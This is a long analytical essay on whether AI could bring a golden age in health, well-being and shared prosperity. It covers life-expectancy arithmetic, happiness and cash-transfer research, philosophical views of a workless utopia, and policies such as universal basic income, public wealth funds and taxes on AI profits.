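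Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

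If Anthropic's account is right, AI can already finish in a day a search that might take a research team far longer. But as of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does, and turning it into a medical tool would take much more work. So this result supports Amodei's claim about how quickly AI can make discoveries, but not yet his claim about how quickly it can cure diseases.

### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

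Old age brings many deadly diseases at once, so someone who survives cancer may soon die of heart disease or dementia. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only a little over three years to US life expectancy.

A simple model gives a similar answer. In rich countries, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age. If a cure prevents a share *c* of deaths at every age, life expectancy rises by roughly

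8 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) years.

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in many rich countries, and the formula then gives 3.3 years.

| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Added years of life |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.2 |
| 25 percent | 3.3 |
| 50 percent | 8 |
| 75 percent | 16 |
| 90 percent | 27 |

Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 by cutting death rates by the same proportion at every age would take a 430-fold reduction. An 80-year-old would need to have about the same risk of dying as a 10-year-old has now.

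Slowing ageing would add more because it would reduce the risk of nearly every disease of old age at once. If the risk of death after age 30 doubled every ten years instead of every eight, life expectancy would rise by nine or ten years, which is more than preventing half of all deaths would add. If the risk doubled every 16 years, the gain would be about 35 years. *Tragedy and delight* points out that slower ageing would also make illness less common at any given age, so people would have more years of good health as well as longer lives.

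Nobody has yet shown that a drug can slow ageing in humans. Amodei mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and turtles that live for 200 years, though the turtles' lifespan doesn't show that a treatment could make humans live that long. Researchers would also need a way to measure ageing within a few years, since waiting for people to die would take decades. A blood test may not be enough, because a drug could improve the test result without slowing ageing.

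### The limits to lifespan

Amodei argues that doubling the lifespan would continue a trend, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century. He acknowledges that much of that increase came from saving children. A child saved from measles may gain 70 years, while an 85-year-old saved from a heart attack may gain only a few. Once most children survive, each extra year of life expectancy requires cutting death rates at every adult age by about 8 percent.

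*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against rapid gains. It examines death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. It finds that, overall, gains in life expectancy slowed over that period. It concludes that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

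*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* also accepts that progress has slowed but gives reasons for optimism. Life expectancy is still rising in leading regions such as northern Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, many experts thought most of the possible gains had already been made, but then deaths from heart disease and stroke fell sharply. People have repeatedly outlived earlier estimates of the maximum lifespan. These are good reasons to expect further progress, but none suggests an average lifespan anywhere near 150.

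Olshansky and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Olshansky's forecast explicitly excludes a major slowing of ageing, while the doubled lifespan Amodei describes depends on one. Death rates from the past 30 years are strong evidence about what ordinary medicine can achieve, but they cannot show whether AI will find a way to slow ageing.

Amodei suggests that people who could live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) used the idea to argue that society should prepare for extreme life extension. If that pace continued, people could keep postponing death, though accidents would still kill some of them. Olshansky and colleagues count a rise in life expectancy of just 0.3 years per year as radical. Amodei admits that even if we had a treatment within a decade that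 doubled the human lifespan, we might not know it yet.

### Delivering treatments that already exist

Poor countries could gain many years of life without any new discovery. Kruk and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, estimated that good health care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries in 2016. For comparison, cancer kills roughly 10 million people worldwide each year. About 3.6 million of those 8.6 million people did not get care, and the other 5 million got care that was too poor to save them, so more clinics alone would prevent less than half of these deaths.

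HIV treatment took much longer to reach poor countries than the 5 to 10 years Amodei hopes for. Effective drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996, but it took about 20 years for half of the people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa to receive them. Even that required cheap generic drugs and large international programmes to pay for them, such as the Global Fund and the US government's PEPFAR.

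The design of a treatment can make it easier to deliver. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be simpler to distribute than drugs that patients need with every infection. Amodei also suggests altering mosquitoes so that they cannot carry the disease, which could protect people who never visit a clinic. A determined vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox, even in countries with weak health systems. Treatment for chronic illnesses such as diabetes is harder to deliver because patients need regular tests, reliable supplies of medicine and trained staff for the rest of their lives.

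AI could take over some of the work of doctors, who are scarce in poor countries. Utah, a much richer place, is testing this. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) describes a system from the company Nolla Health that treats acne without a doctor's visit, prescribing only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

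Such a system could save patients time and money. But acne creams carry little risk, so the pilot will not show whether AI can safely treat malaria or heart failure. A poor country would also need pharmacies with medicine in stock and officials who could spot and stop a system that made dangerous mistakes.

### What modest and golden-age health would require

A modest outcome might mean three to five more years of life expectancy in rich countries over the next 25 years. The formula suggests that death rates would have to fall by about a quarter to a third at every age. This could happen even if drug development stayed as slow and unreliable as it is now, as long as existing treatments kept spreading and new health problems did not cancel out the gains.

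A golden age would require most people to live roughly ten years longer, with most of those years healthy. To achieve this, medicine would have to prevent more than half of deaths at every age, or slow ageing by about a fifth from early adulthood. A new drug would have to enter human trials by about 2036 to reach most patients by 2051, assuming ten years of development and five years to spread. Halving the development time would move that deadline to 2041. AI would therefore have to find treatments that succeed much more often in Phase 2 trials, and regulators and hospitals would have to test them faster without missing serious harms.

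A golden age in health would require much less than doubling the lifespan. But because most people live outside rich countries, it would depend on poorer countries having enough clinics, trained staff and steady funding to use new treatments soon after approval.

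## Whether more wealth and less work would make lives better

In a golden age, most people would be several times richer, and AGI might free them from having to work. Researchers have argued for more than fifty years about how much better money makes people's lives, partly because they disagree about how to measure a good life. They know even less about life without work, since no society has tried it.

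### Measuring welfare when goods change

Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods that existed then, such as horses and carriages, would have done little for him. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use his case to argue that long-run progress comes mainly from new and better goods, which output statistics measure badly.

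They imagine an economy that at first produces only food. It gets 5 percent better at this every year, so output grows by 5 percent a year, even though people can enjoy only so much food. Then someone invents the string quartet, a service that improves by only 1 percent a year. People spend more and more on music, and growth falls towards 1 percent. The statistics eventually show far less output than if nobody had invented quartets, although people are better off with them. AI could make output a misleading measure of welfare in the same way. A wave of new medicines and services might raise welfare much more than output, while ever more of the same goods might raise output much more than welfare.

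Trammell and Jones instead infer welfare from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year, economists put the "value of a statistical life" at $10 million. Someone who dies loses all their remaining lifetime welfare, *W*, so this value equals *W* divided by the welfare that one more dollar would bring.

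Nobody can observe the welfare from one more dollar, but saving reveals how fast it changes. If people could earn high interest and still don't save more, they must expect an extra dollar to matter much less to them later. The growth rate of lifetime welfare is then

*g*(*W*) = *g*(*VSL*) + *ρ* − *i*,

where *VSL* is the value of a statistical life, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount future welfare, and *i* is the interest rate. In Trammell and Jones's main calculation for the United States, *VSL* grew by 6.0 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, *ρ* was 1 percent and *i* averaged 4.7 percent. Welfare thus grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. A second version, which assumes that *VSL* rises in proportion to income, gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which puts consumption into a fixed formula with diminishing returns, shows only a doubling.

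The result depends heavily on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on Treasury bills, the US government's short-term debt, because investors accept low interest on such a safe and convenient asset. The table shows the second version's result at other rates.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime welfare in 2024 relative to 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 times |
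| 1 point higher (the main assumption) | 5.1 times |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 times |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 times |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 times |

The timing of the gains is also odd. In the main calculation, welfare grew by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s but shrank by 0.5 percent a year after 1980. Taken literally, these figures mean that Americans lost about a fifth of their lifetime welfare while they gained the internet, mobile phones and better treatment for heart disease. People may also pay more to avoid death for reasons other than a better life. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes Trammell and Jones's own example, that fewer people now believe in heaven. The food and quartets example is a good reason to distrust output as a measure of welfare, but the fivefold figure is too unreliable to use instead.

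### Do people become happier as their country grows richer?

Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people and richer countries report more happiness, but countries do not seem to become happier as they grow richer. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) defends this finding with data he and Easterlin collected for up to 123 countries. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet its people became less satisfied. India's economy also grew fast, but happiness there stagnated.

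Economic growth may fail to make people happier because they judge their income against their neighbours' incomes, which rise too. People also get used to what they have, and growth can bring pollution, inequality and distrust that cancel out its benefits. O'Connor cites research by Malgorzata Mikucka and colleagues, who found that happiness was more likely to rise with growth where inequality was stable or falling and people kept their trust in one another. If so, AI might make a country richer without making it happier if the gains go mostly to a few people.

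Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate implies that one extra percentage point of annual growth would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. At that rate, a golden age in which growth rose from 2 to 6.6 percent a year for 25 years would add a little over one point, a substantial improvement. But this calculation extends the estimate far beyond the data, and they found no statistically significant link between long-run growth and happiness in either developed or less developed countries.

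Critics dispute the finding itself. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019* examined 118 series of happiness data from 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years, and found a considerable correlation between happiness and growth. O'Connor objects that many such studies pick up recessions and recoveries. Happiness falls when the economy shrinks and rises when it recovers, so the two can move together for years without any long-run link. O'Connor and Easterlin therefore put 13 formerly communist countries in a separate group, because surveys there began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. That choice is defensible, but it removes some of the cases that best support a link between growth and happiness.

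How people use the happiness scale may also change. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, suggest that people rate their lives more strictly as they see better lives become possible. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 ten years ago and rates it 7 today, but now says it was a 5 back then. If she remembers correctly, her old 7 equals a 5 on her present scale, and her life has improved. Prati and Senik use such differences, allowing for faulty memory, to correct Americans' ratings from 1959 to 2008. The corrected ratings rise roughly in step with income, health and education.

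Alternatively, the woman may have been just as happy ten years ago but have forgotten it, because she now thinks of her old flat and low salary rather than how she felt. Prati and Senik acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether people are using a stricter scale or have really adapted. Their most persuasive evidence comes from Ukraine, where people reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. The corrected figures show a large fall. If average scores can miss a fall that large, they could also miss the effects of decades of economic growth.

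### Income and day-to-day feelings

Studies that compare people at one time avoid a scale that changes over the years, though different people may still use the scale differently. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021. To resolve the disagreement, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers analysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). His phone app had asked 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and had collected more than 1.7 million answers.

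Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000. It levelled off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, perhaps because more money does little for grief or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this continued rise because they relied on yes-or-no survey questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Most people said yes, so the answers could be used to identify unhappy people but not to tell the fairly happy from the very happy.

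The steady rise supports the assumption that each doubling of income adds about the same amount of welfare, but the amount is small. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. At that rate, a fivefold rise in income would add about three points and a 33-fold rise about six. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. These comparisons don't show that money made people happier, since cheerful people might earn more.

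### Lottery winners and cash trials

Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides who gets the money. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after they had won or lost, and compared only those who had the same chance of each prize. Every $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain showed no sign of fading, which is evidence that people don't fully adapt to new wealth. Most of it came from winners' satisfaction with their finances. Effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most winners kept working and cut their hours only slightly.

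Two recent trials of regular cash payments gave opposite results. In one, which OpenResearch helped to run in the United States, 1,000 low-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments reduced stress and improved access to food in the first year, but that both effects then disappeared. Over the whole trial, the results rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations. Physical health showed no measured improvement either, though participants were about 30 on average and three years is a short time.

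In Germany, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years, while 1,580 others did not. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. An index combining the three was still almost as high 18 months after the payments stopped. Recipients slept more, spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends, saved a third of the money and gave away 7 to 8 percent. They were no more likely to leave the workforce.

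| | OpenResearch trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Increase in household income | About 40 percent | 46 to 110 percent |
| Household | About three people on average | One person at the start |
| Effect on mental health | None after the first year | 0.31 standard deviations |

Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments worked better because each recipient lived alone and controlled all the money. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so recipients may have had more freedom to change their lives. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't account for the size of the effect. Per dollar, the German payments raised life satisfaction more than twenty times as much as the Swedish lottery prizes did. Regular payments may bring a feeling of security that a lump sum doesn't, but the German result came from 107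 recipients and needs to be replicated before anyone bases a forecast on it.

Lotteries and trials also make a few people richer but not their neighbours. If AI made everyone richer, nobody would gain relative to others, so the effect on happiness could be smaller. But the effect could also be larger if AI led to things that lottery winners cannot buy today, such as cures that have not been invented yet.

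### Life without a job

The best-known study of joblessness comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that about three quarters of its families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. They took less part in politics and borrowed about half as many library books, even though loans had become free. Men drifted through the day and lost track of time. Women, who still had homes to run on very little money, kept more of their routine.

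Jahoda later concluded that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Using surveys that followed German men over several years in the 1980s, the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that losing a job reduced the men's life satisfaction far more than the loss of income could explain.

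Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Using British data, the economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt people less when many others around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their daily routines hardly changed. People who retired straight from a job were about as satisfied as before. As pensioners, the unemployed no longer had to see themselves as people who ought to have a job. That is encouraging for a world where nobody is expected to work, but Marienthal shows that sharing unemployment with neighbours is not enough when everyone is poor and without prospects.

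Unemployment looks less harmful when measured by people's feelings during the day than by their overall life satisfaction. In a 2010 study, Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to describe a whole day, activity by activity. The unemployed enjoyed each activity less than employed people did, but they spent no time working or commuting, which people tend to enjoy least. Overall, their days felt about as good. A hedonist might therefore worry much less about a workless world than someone who counts purpose and achievement as good in themselves.

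| People without a job | How they fare | How a workless world would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers in Marienthal | Many became apathetic | People might be rich and secure |
| Unemployed people today | Much less satisfied with life | Nobody would expect them to have a job |
| Pensioners | About as satisfied as before | People would never have had a career to look back on |
| Lottery winners | Slightly more satisfied | Winners can keep their jobs, and most do |

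In a society where most people work, those who don't can still depend on institutions supported by work. Schools prepare children for jobs, the working week determines when friends can meet, and many people find friends or partners through work. A workless society would need other ways to organize education, coordinate free time and bring people together. A generation brought up without careers might find these more easily than adults who suddenly lost theirs. Keynes dreaded this period of adjustment, and its difficulty would depend greatly on how fast the change came.

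### Goods that not everyone can have

Abundance cannot give everyone the best house in town. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things "positional goods" because their value depends on how a person's share compares with other people's. If everyone becomes 33 times richer and bids for the same hundred houses by the sea, prices can rise 33-fold and the same hundred families may end up living there. In a Times of Israel blog post, Smith gives the example of places at Oxford and Harvard. AI could teach everyone as well as any professor, but it could not give everyone a place that is valued because few people get one. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects positional goods to stay scarce after AGI, along with land, human attention and care.

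A simple formula shows how much rank could matter. Suppose a person's welfare depends on both their own income, *y*, and the average income, *ȳ*:

welfare = ln *y* − *k* × ln *ȳ*.

*k* ranges from 0, where people do not care about rank, to 1, where they care about nothing else. One person who becomes 33 times richer gains 3.5 units whatever *k* is, because the average hardly moves. If everyone becomes 33 times richer, each gains only (1 − *k*) × 3.5, which is 1.75 units if *k* is 0.5 and nothing if *k* is 1. The formula therefore reproduces Easterlin's paradox, in which richer people are happier at any one time but growth does little for average happiness.

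Surveys suggest that people care about rank more for some goods than for others. In a 1998 study by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of the respondents preferred earning $50,000 when others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 when others earned $200,000. Far fewer preferred a shorter holiday that was still longer than other people's. These choices were hypothetical, and some respondents may have considered that higher earners would push up house prices. But if rank matters less for free time and health than for income, a golden age might improve lives more through shorter hours and better medicine than through higher spending.

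In a world without work, people could compete for rank in many ways. A town can have only one richest resident, but its best singer, gardener and chess player can each be respected by people who care about that activity. This would make the competition less harsh but wouldn't end it, since some people would not be good at anything that others admired.

### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely, governments managed it well and everyone shared in the wealth. He distinguishes several grades of utopia:

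- A governance and culture utopia has good laws and customs but still has to divide scarce goods.
- A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of material goods for everyone.
- In a post-work utopia, machines do nearly all the jobs.
- In a post-instrumental utopia, people do not need to make an effort for any practical purpose.
- In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their bodies, minds and surroundings as they like.

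Most earlier utopias were what Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls "shallow". People in them still fall ill, for example, but everyone gets good free care. A golden age would also be shallow, and even a post-work society would leave people plenty to do. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. His answer is a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation.

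Bostrom thinks the deeper problem, which he calls "deep redundancy", is that machines could also make hobbies and self-improvement unnecessary. People now exercise partly to stay fit and study partly to learn, and even a billionaire can't get those benefits without the effort. If tiny robots could condition muscles overnight and an AI could write knowledge directly into the brain, nobody would need to exercise or study for these reasons. Deep redundancy depends on technologies that nobody has built, and some, such as memory editing, may be far harder to develop than office automation.

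Bostrom is nevertheless optimistic. Enhanced minds could feel far more pleasure and see far more beauty than people can today. They could also stay active, because an AI could design tasks that tested their abilities. He calls the aims of such tasks "artificial purpose". A mountaineer already has such a purpose when she climbs a peak she could reach by helicopter. People could also keep up traditions that only people can, or do something because a friend wanted them in particular to do it. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists the latter as the "gift of purpose".

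Such lives might lack meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards what is good in a way that produces something of value, so people whose efforts changed nothing would not have meaningful lives. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good things around them, and that a utopia would give them more chances to do so. Hammerton finds this theory of meaning plausible but notes that Bostrom does not defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, so readers cannot judge whether the trade would be a good one.

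Arena Magazine instead criticises Bostrom for considering only how humans would fare. In a plastic utopia, many people would change themselves until they were no longer recognisably human, and much of the population might be digital. Such beings might not want purpose the way people do now. But if people could remove their wish to be useful, they would have to decide whether that solved the problem or only stopped them from noticing it.

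### Games, challenges and being needed

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that jobs are bad for many people and getting worse, because they leave workers insecure and under someone else's control. He compares two ways to live well afterwards. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with machines to keep up with them. Danaher sees its appeal but fears it could prolong the competition and dependence that make work bad. He prefers a "virtual utopia", where people devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose stakes they have chosen. Much of this could happen without virtual reality technology, because he counts ordinary games such as chess and football as virtual.

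Danaher draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still devote their lives to chess. Players can enjoy a skill, and spectators can admire it, even when a machine is better at it. But most chess players also have jobs, families and other places where they are useful, so their enjoyment does not show that games alone would be enough for a good life.

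In "Fun Theory", a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted future lives to offer more than games. They would include real challenges, new things to learn and steady improvement, so that people always had something to look forward to. He criticised the Culture, the rich society in Iain M. Banks's novels, because its superintelligent Minds leave people with little of importance to do. He preferred not to create such superiors for people to live alongside. An AI might instead improve the background conditions of life, much as good laws do, and leave people to solve many of their own problems.

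Leaving some problems unsolved would keep human effort meaningful, but somebody would have to choose which ones. Few parents would accept an AI letting their child stay ill so that a doctor could have the satisfaction of finding a cure. People would much more readily accept being left problems that harm only those who have agreed to face them, such as how to build a house by hand or settle a quarrel between friends. The more strictly society limits unsolved problems to this kind, the more Yudkowsky's challenges resemble Danaher's games.

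Some philosophers think games would leave out what matters most about work. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued in 2016 that jobs give people a chance to contribute to society, as well as to excel, belong to a community and earn recognition. A retired nurse could excel at chess, but playing it would not help patients as her nursing did. If this objection is right, generous payments and good hobbies would not fully replace work, and people might reasonably want to keep some jobs for themselves even when machines could do them better.

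However, people can matter to others without being the best at a task. A child wants her own father at the school play, even if a stranger would be more attentive. Friends, partners and choir members need one another in the same way. An AI could take over the practical side of these relationships without removing that need. People would stop needing one another in this way only if they came to prefer artificial company. Yudkowsky warned against artificial partners so appealing that they would have this effect on men and women.

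## Economic policies that would spread the gains

Governments can spread the gains from AI by helping people earn more, paying them out of taxes, or giving them part of the capital that produces the income. Helping people earn more works best while most people still have jobs. If machines took over most work, labour's share of income would probably collapse, and people would need payments or capital to live well.

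### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining programmes pay for courses, and sometimes for living costs, so that people whose jobs are disappearing can move to others. Wage insurance tops up the wages of people whose new job pays less than their old one. If a translator who earned $60,000 a year can only find work as a care assistant for $40,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays her $10,000 a year for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, it goes only to people who take a new job. The United States ran such a programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to imports. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that workers old enough to qualify were more likely to be employed in the short run.

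Economists like retraining much more than the alternatives. When Karger and colleagues surveyed economists about six policies, 72 percent supported retraining, 37 percent a universal basic income, and 14 percent a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. The public differed most from economists on the job guarantee, which 57 percent of the public supported.

Even the economists expected little from retraining. In the scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they thought it would raise the share of American adults in the workforce by one percentage point, or 2.8 million people. They expected that share to fall by 3.5 points, so retraining would undo less than a third of the fall. They gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. If AI could soon do the new jobs too, a retrained worker would gain a few more years of work at most.

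### Universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, about 13 percent of national output. No country has a permanent UBI.

That cost is less frightening than it looks, because most people would pay part of the money back in tax. A negative income tax gives the same result with smaller sums. The government pays each person

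payment = *G* − *t* × income,

where *G* is the guaranteed minimum and *t* is the rate at which the payment shrinks as income rises. If *G* is $12,000 and *t* is 40 percent, someone with no income receives $12,000, someone who earns $15,000 receives $6,000, and someone who earns $30,000 receives nothing. Above that, people pay tax. A UBI of $12,000 with a 40 percent tax on all other income leaves everyone with exactly the same money. The real cost in both cases is that people keep only 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn, which may lead some of them to work less. The economists in the survey expected a UBI to shrink the workforce by two percentage points. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found only small effects on work.

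A UBI also has to grow with the economy. A $12,000 payment is 13 percent of output per person when that output is $90,000, but only 1.3 percent when it is $900,000. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to total capital income, because most income would go to owners of capital after full automation. Those owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases in the payment.

AI might make a universal basic income (UBI) affordable. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could pay for a UBI worth 11 percent of output, without new taxes, once AI reaches about five to six times the productivity of existing automation. This holds even if no new jobs appear. At today's US output, 11 percent is almost $10,000 per person a year. The result comes from a simple model of the economy, and it requires the government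 to collect its share of the profits even if AI companies try to move them abroad.

### Public wealth funds and universal basic capital

Governments could also give people a stake in capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over it. A universal basic income gives them very little, since they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares, votes at shareholder meetings and receives dividends, which it can pay out or spend on services. With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and receives the dividends directly.

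One version of universal basic capital, which Growiec and colleagues attribute to Garman, would make large companies transfer part of their stock to a public fund. The fund would give everyone equal "supershares". Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to sell or accumulate them, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. This happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen came to own much of Russian industry.

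Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might spread ownership directly instead of paying a UBI and letting people choose whether to buy shares. First, people might save too little or invest badly. Second, widely spread ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, so each person's shares would also benefit others. Third, a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot. This last reason favours a public fund over individual accounts, at least while many AI companies stay private.

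### What a public stake would pay

Suppose the public owns the same share of all the country's capital. The yearly dividend per person is then

dividend = public stake × capital share of income × output per person.

With a 20 percent stake, output of $90,000 per person and a capital share of 40 percent, the dividend is 0.2 × 0.4 × $90,000 = $7,200. If output rises to $900,000 and the capital share to 80 percent, the dividend is 0.2 × 0.8 × $900,000 = $144,000. The dividend rises twentyfold because output rises tenfold and capital's share doubles.

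These figures are too high, because owners must spend part of their income replacing worn-out machines and building new ones. US investment is now about a fifth of output. If it all comes out of capital income, 20 percent of output is left for owners, and the dividend is $3,600. An economy growing at 30 percent a year might invest half its output, which would leave 30 percent for owners and a dividend of $54,000.

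| Situation | 5 percent stake | 20 percent stake | 50 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of $90,000, capital share 40 percent | $1,800 | $7,200 | $18,000 |
| The same, after investment | $900 | $3,600 | $9,000 |
| Output of $900,000, capital share 80 percent | $36,000 | $144,000 | $360,000 |
| The same, after investment | $13,500 | $54,000 | $135,000 |

With modest gains, even a 20 percent stake in the whole economy would only supplement people's wages. Retraining, wage insurance and a negative income tax would do more for those who lost their jobs, because the money would go to them instead of to everyone. In a golden age, the same stake would pay $54,000 a person, but that would only replace today's average income from work (60 percent of $90,000). To make people without other income three times as well off, the public would need a stake of about 60 percent, or a smaller one combined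 with taxes.

A public stake also insures people against a fall in labour's share of income. The dividend is small while that share stays high and people have wages, but it grows without any new law if the share collapses. Growiec and colleagues report that Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood make this argument for spreading ownership of AI companies before anyone knows how AI will develop.

### Alaska and Norway

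Alaska and Norway have both put oil money into public funds, but Trammell and Ho note that Alaska pays out cash while Norway pays for public services. Alaska has sent almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with similar ones and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that residents spent their dividends locally, which created enough jobs to offset people choosing to work less. The dividend is far too small to show what people would do with $54,000 a year.

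The dividend is popular, but the state can cut it. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. After oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by half, and Alaska's supreme court ruled that he could. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments, and Alaska has had no income tax since 1980, so the state now pays for dividends, schools and police from the same money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled in between.

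Norway's government spends about 3 percent of its oil fund each year, which is what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. The fund holds over $300,000 for each Norwegian, so that comes to about $9,000 a person. Norwegians receive it as health care, education and pensions, and a larger share of them have jobs than in the average rich country. The limit on spending is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, yet in 2017 politicians lowered it from 4 percent to 3. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, so its example may be hard to copy.

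Cash dividends give every voter a reason to defend a fund, but Alaska's experience suggests that this isn't enough when the government has little other revenue. A country that replaced income tax with profits from AI would face the same conflict every year between paying dividends and funding the government. A constitutional rule that set the dividend as a fixed share of the fund's earnings would help, since politicians could then change it only openly and with broad support.

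### Taxes on capital, computing and AI use

Governments would have to find new sources of revenue in any case. Mint's *How to share the AI windfall* reports that the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raises about half its tax revenue from labour and another 30 percent from consumption. If labour's share of income halved and tax rates stayed the same, revenue would fall by about a quarter relative to output.

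Economists usually prefer taxes on consumption to taxes on capital because consumption taxes do not discourage saving. Rich owners of AI companies would still buy things, so a higher consumption tax could replace some of the lost revenue. But the tax would not apply to profits they reinvested. If the economy invested half its output, that half would go untaxed and would keep adding to the owners' wealth.

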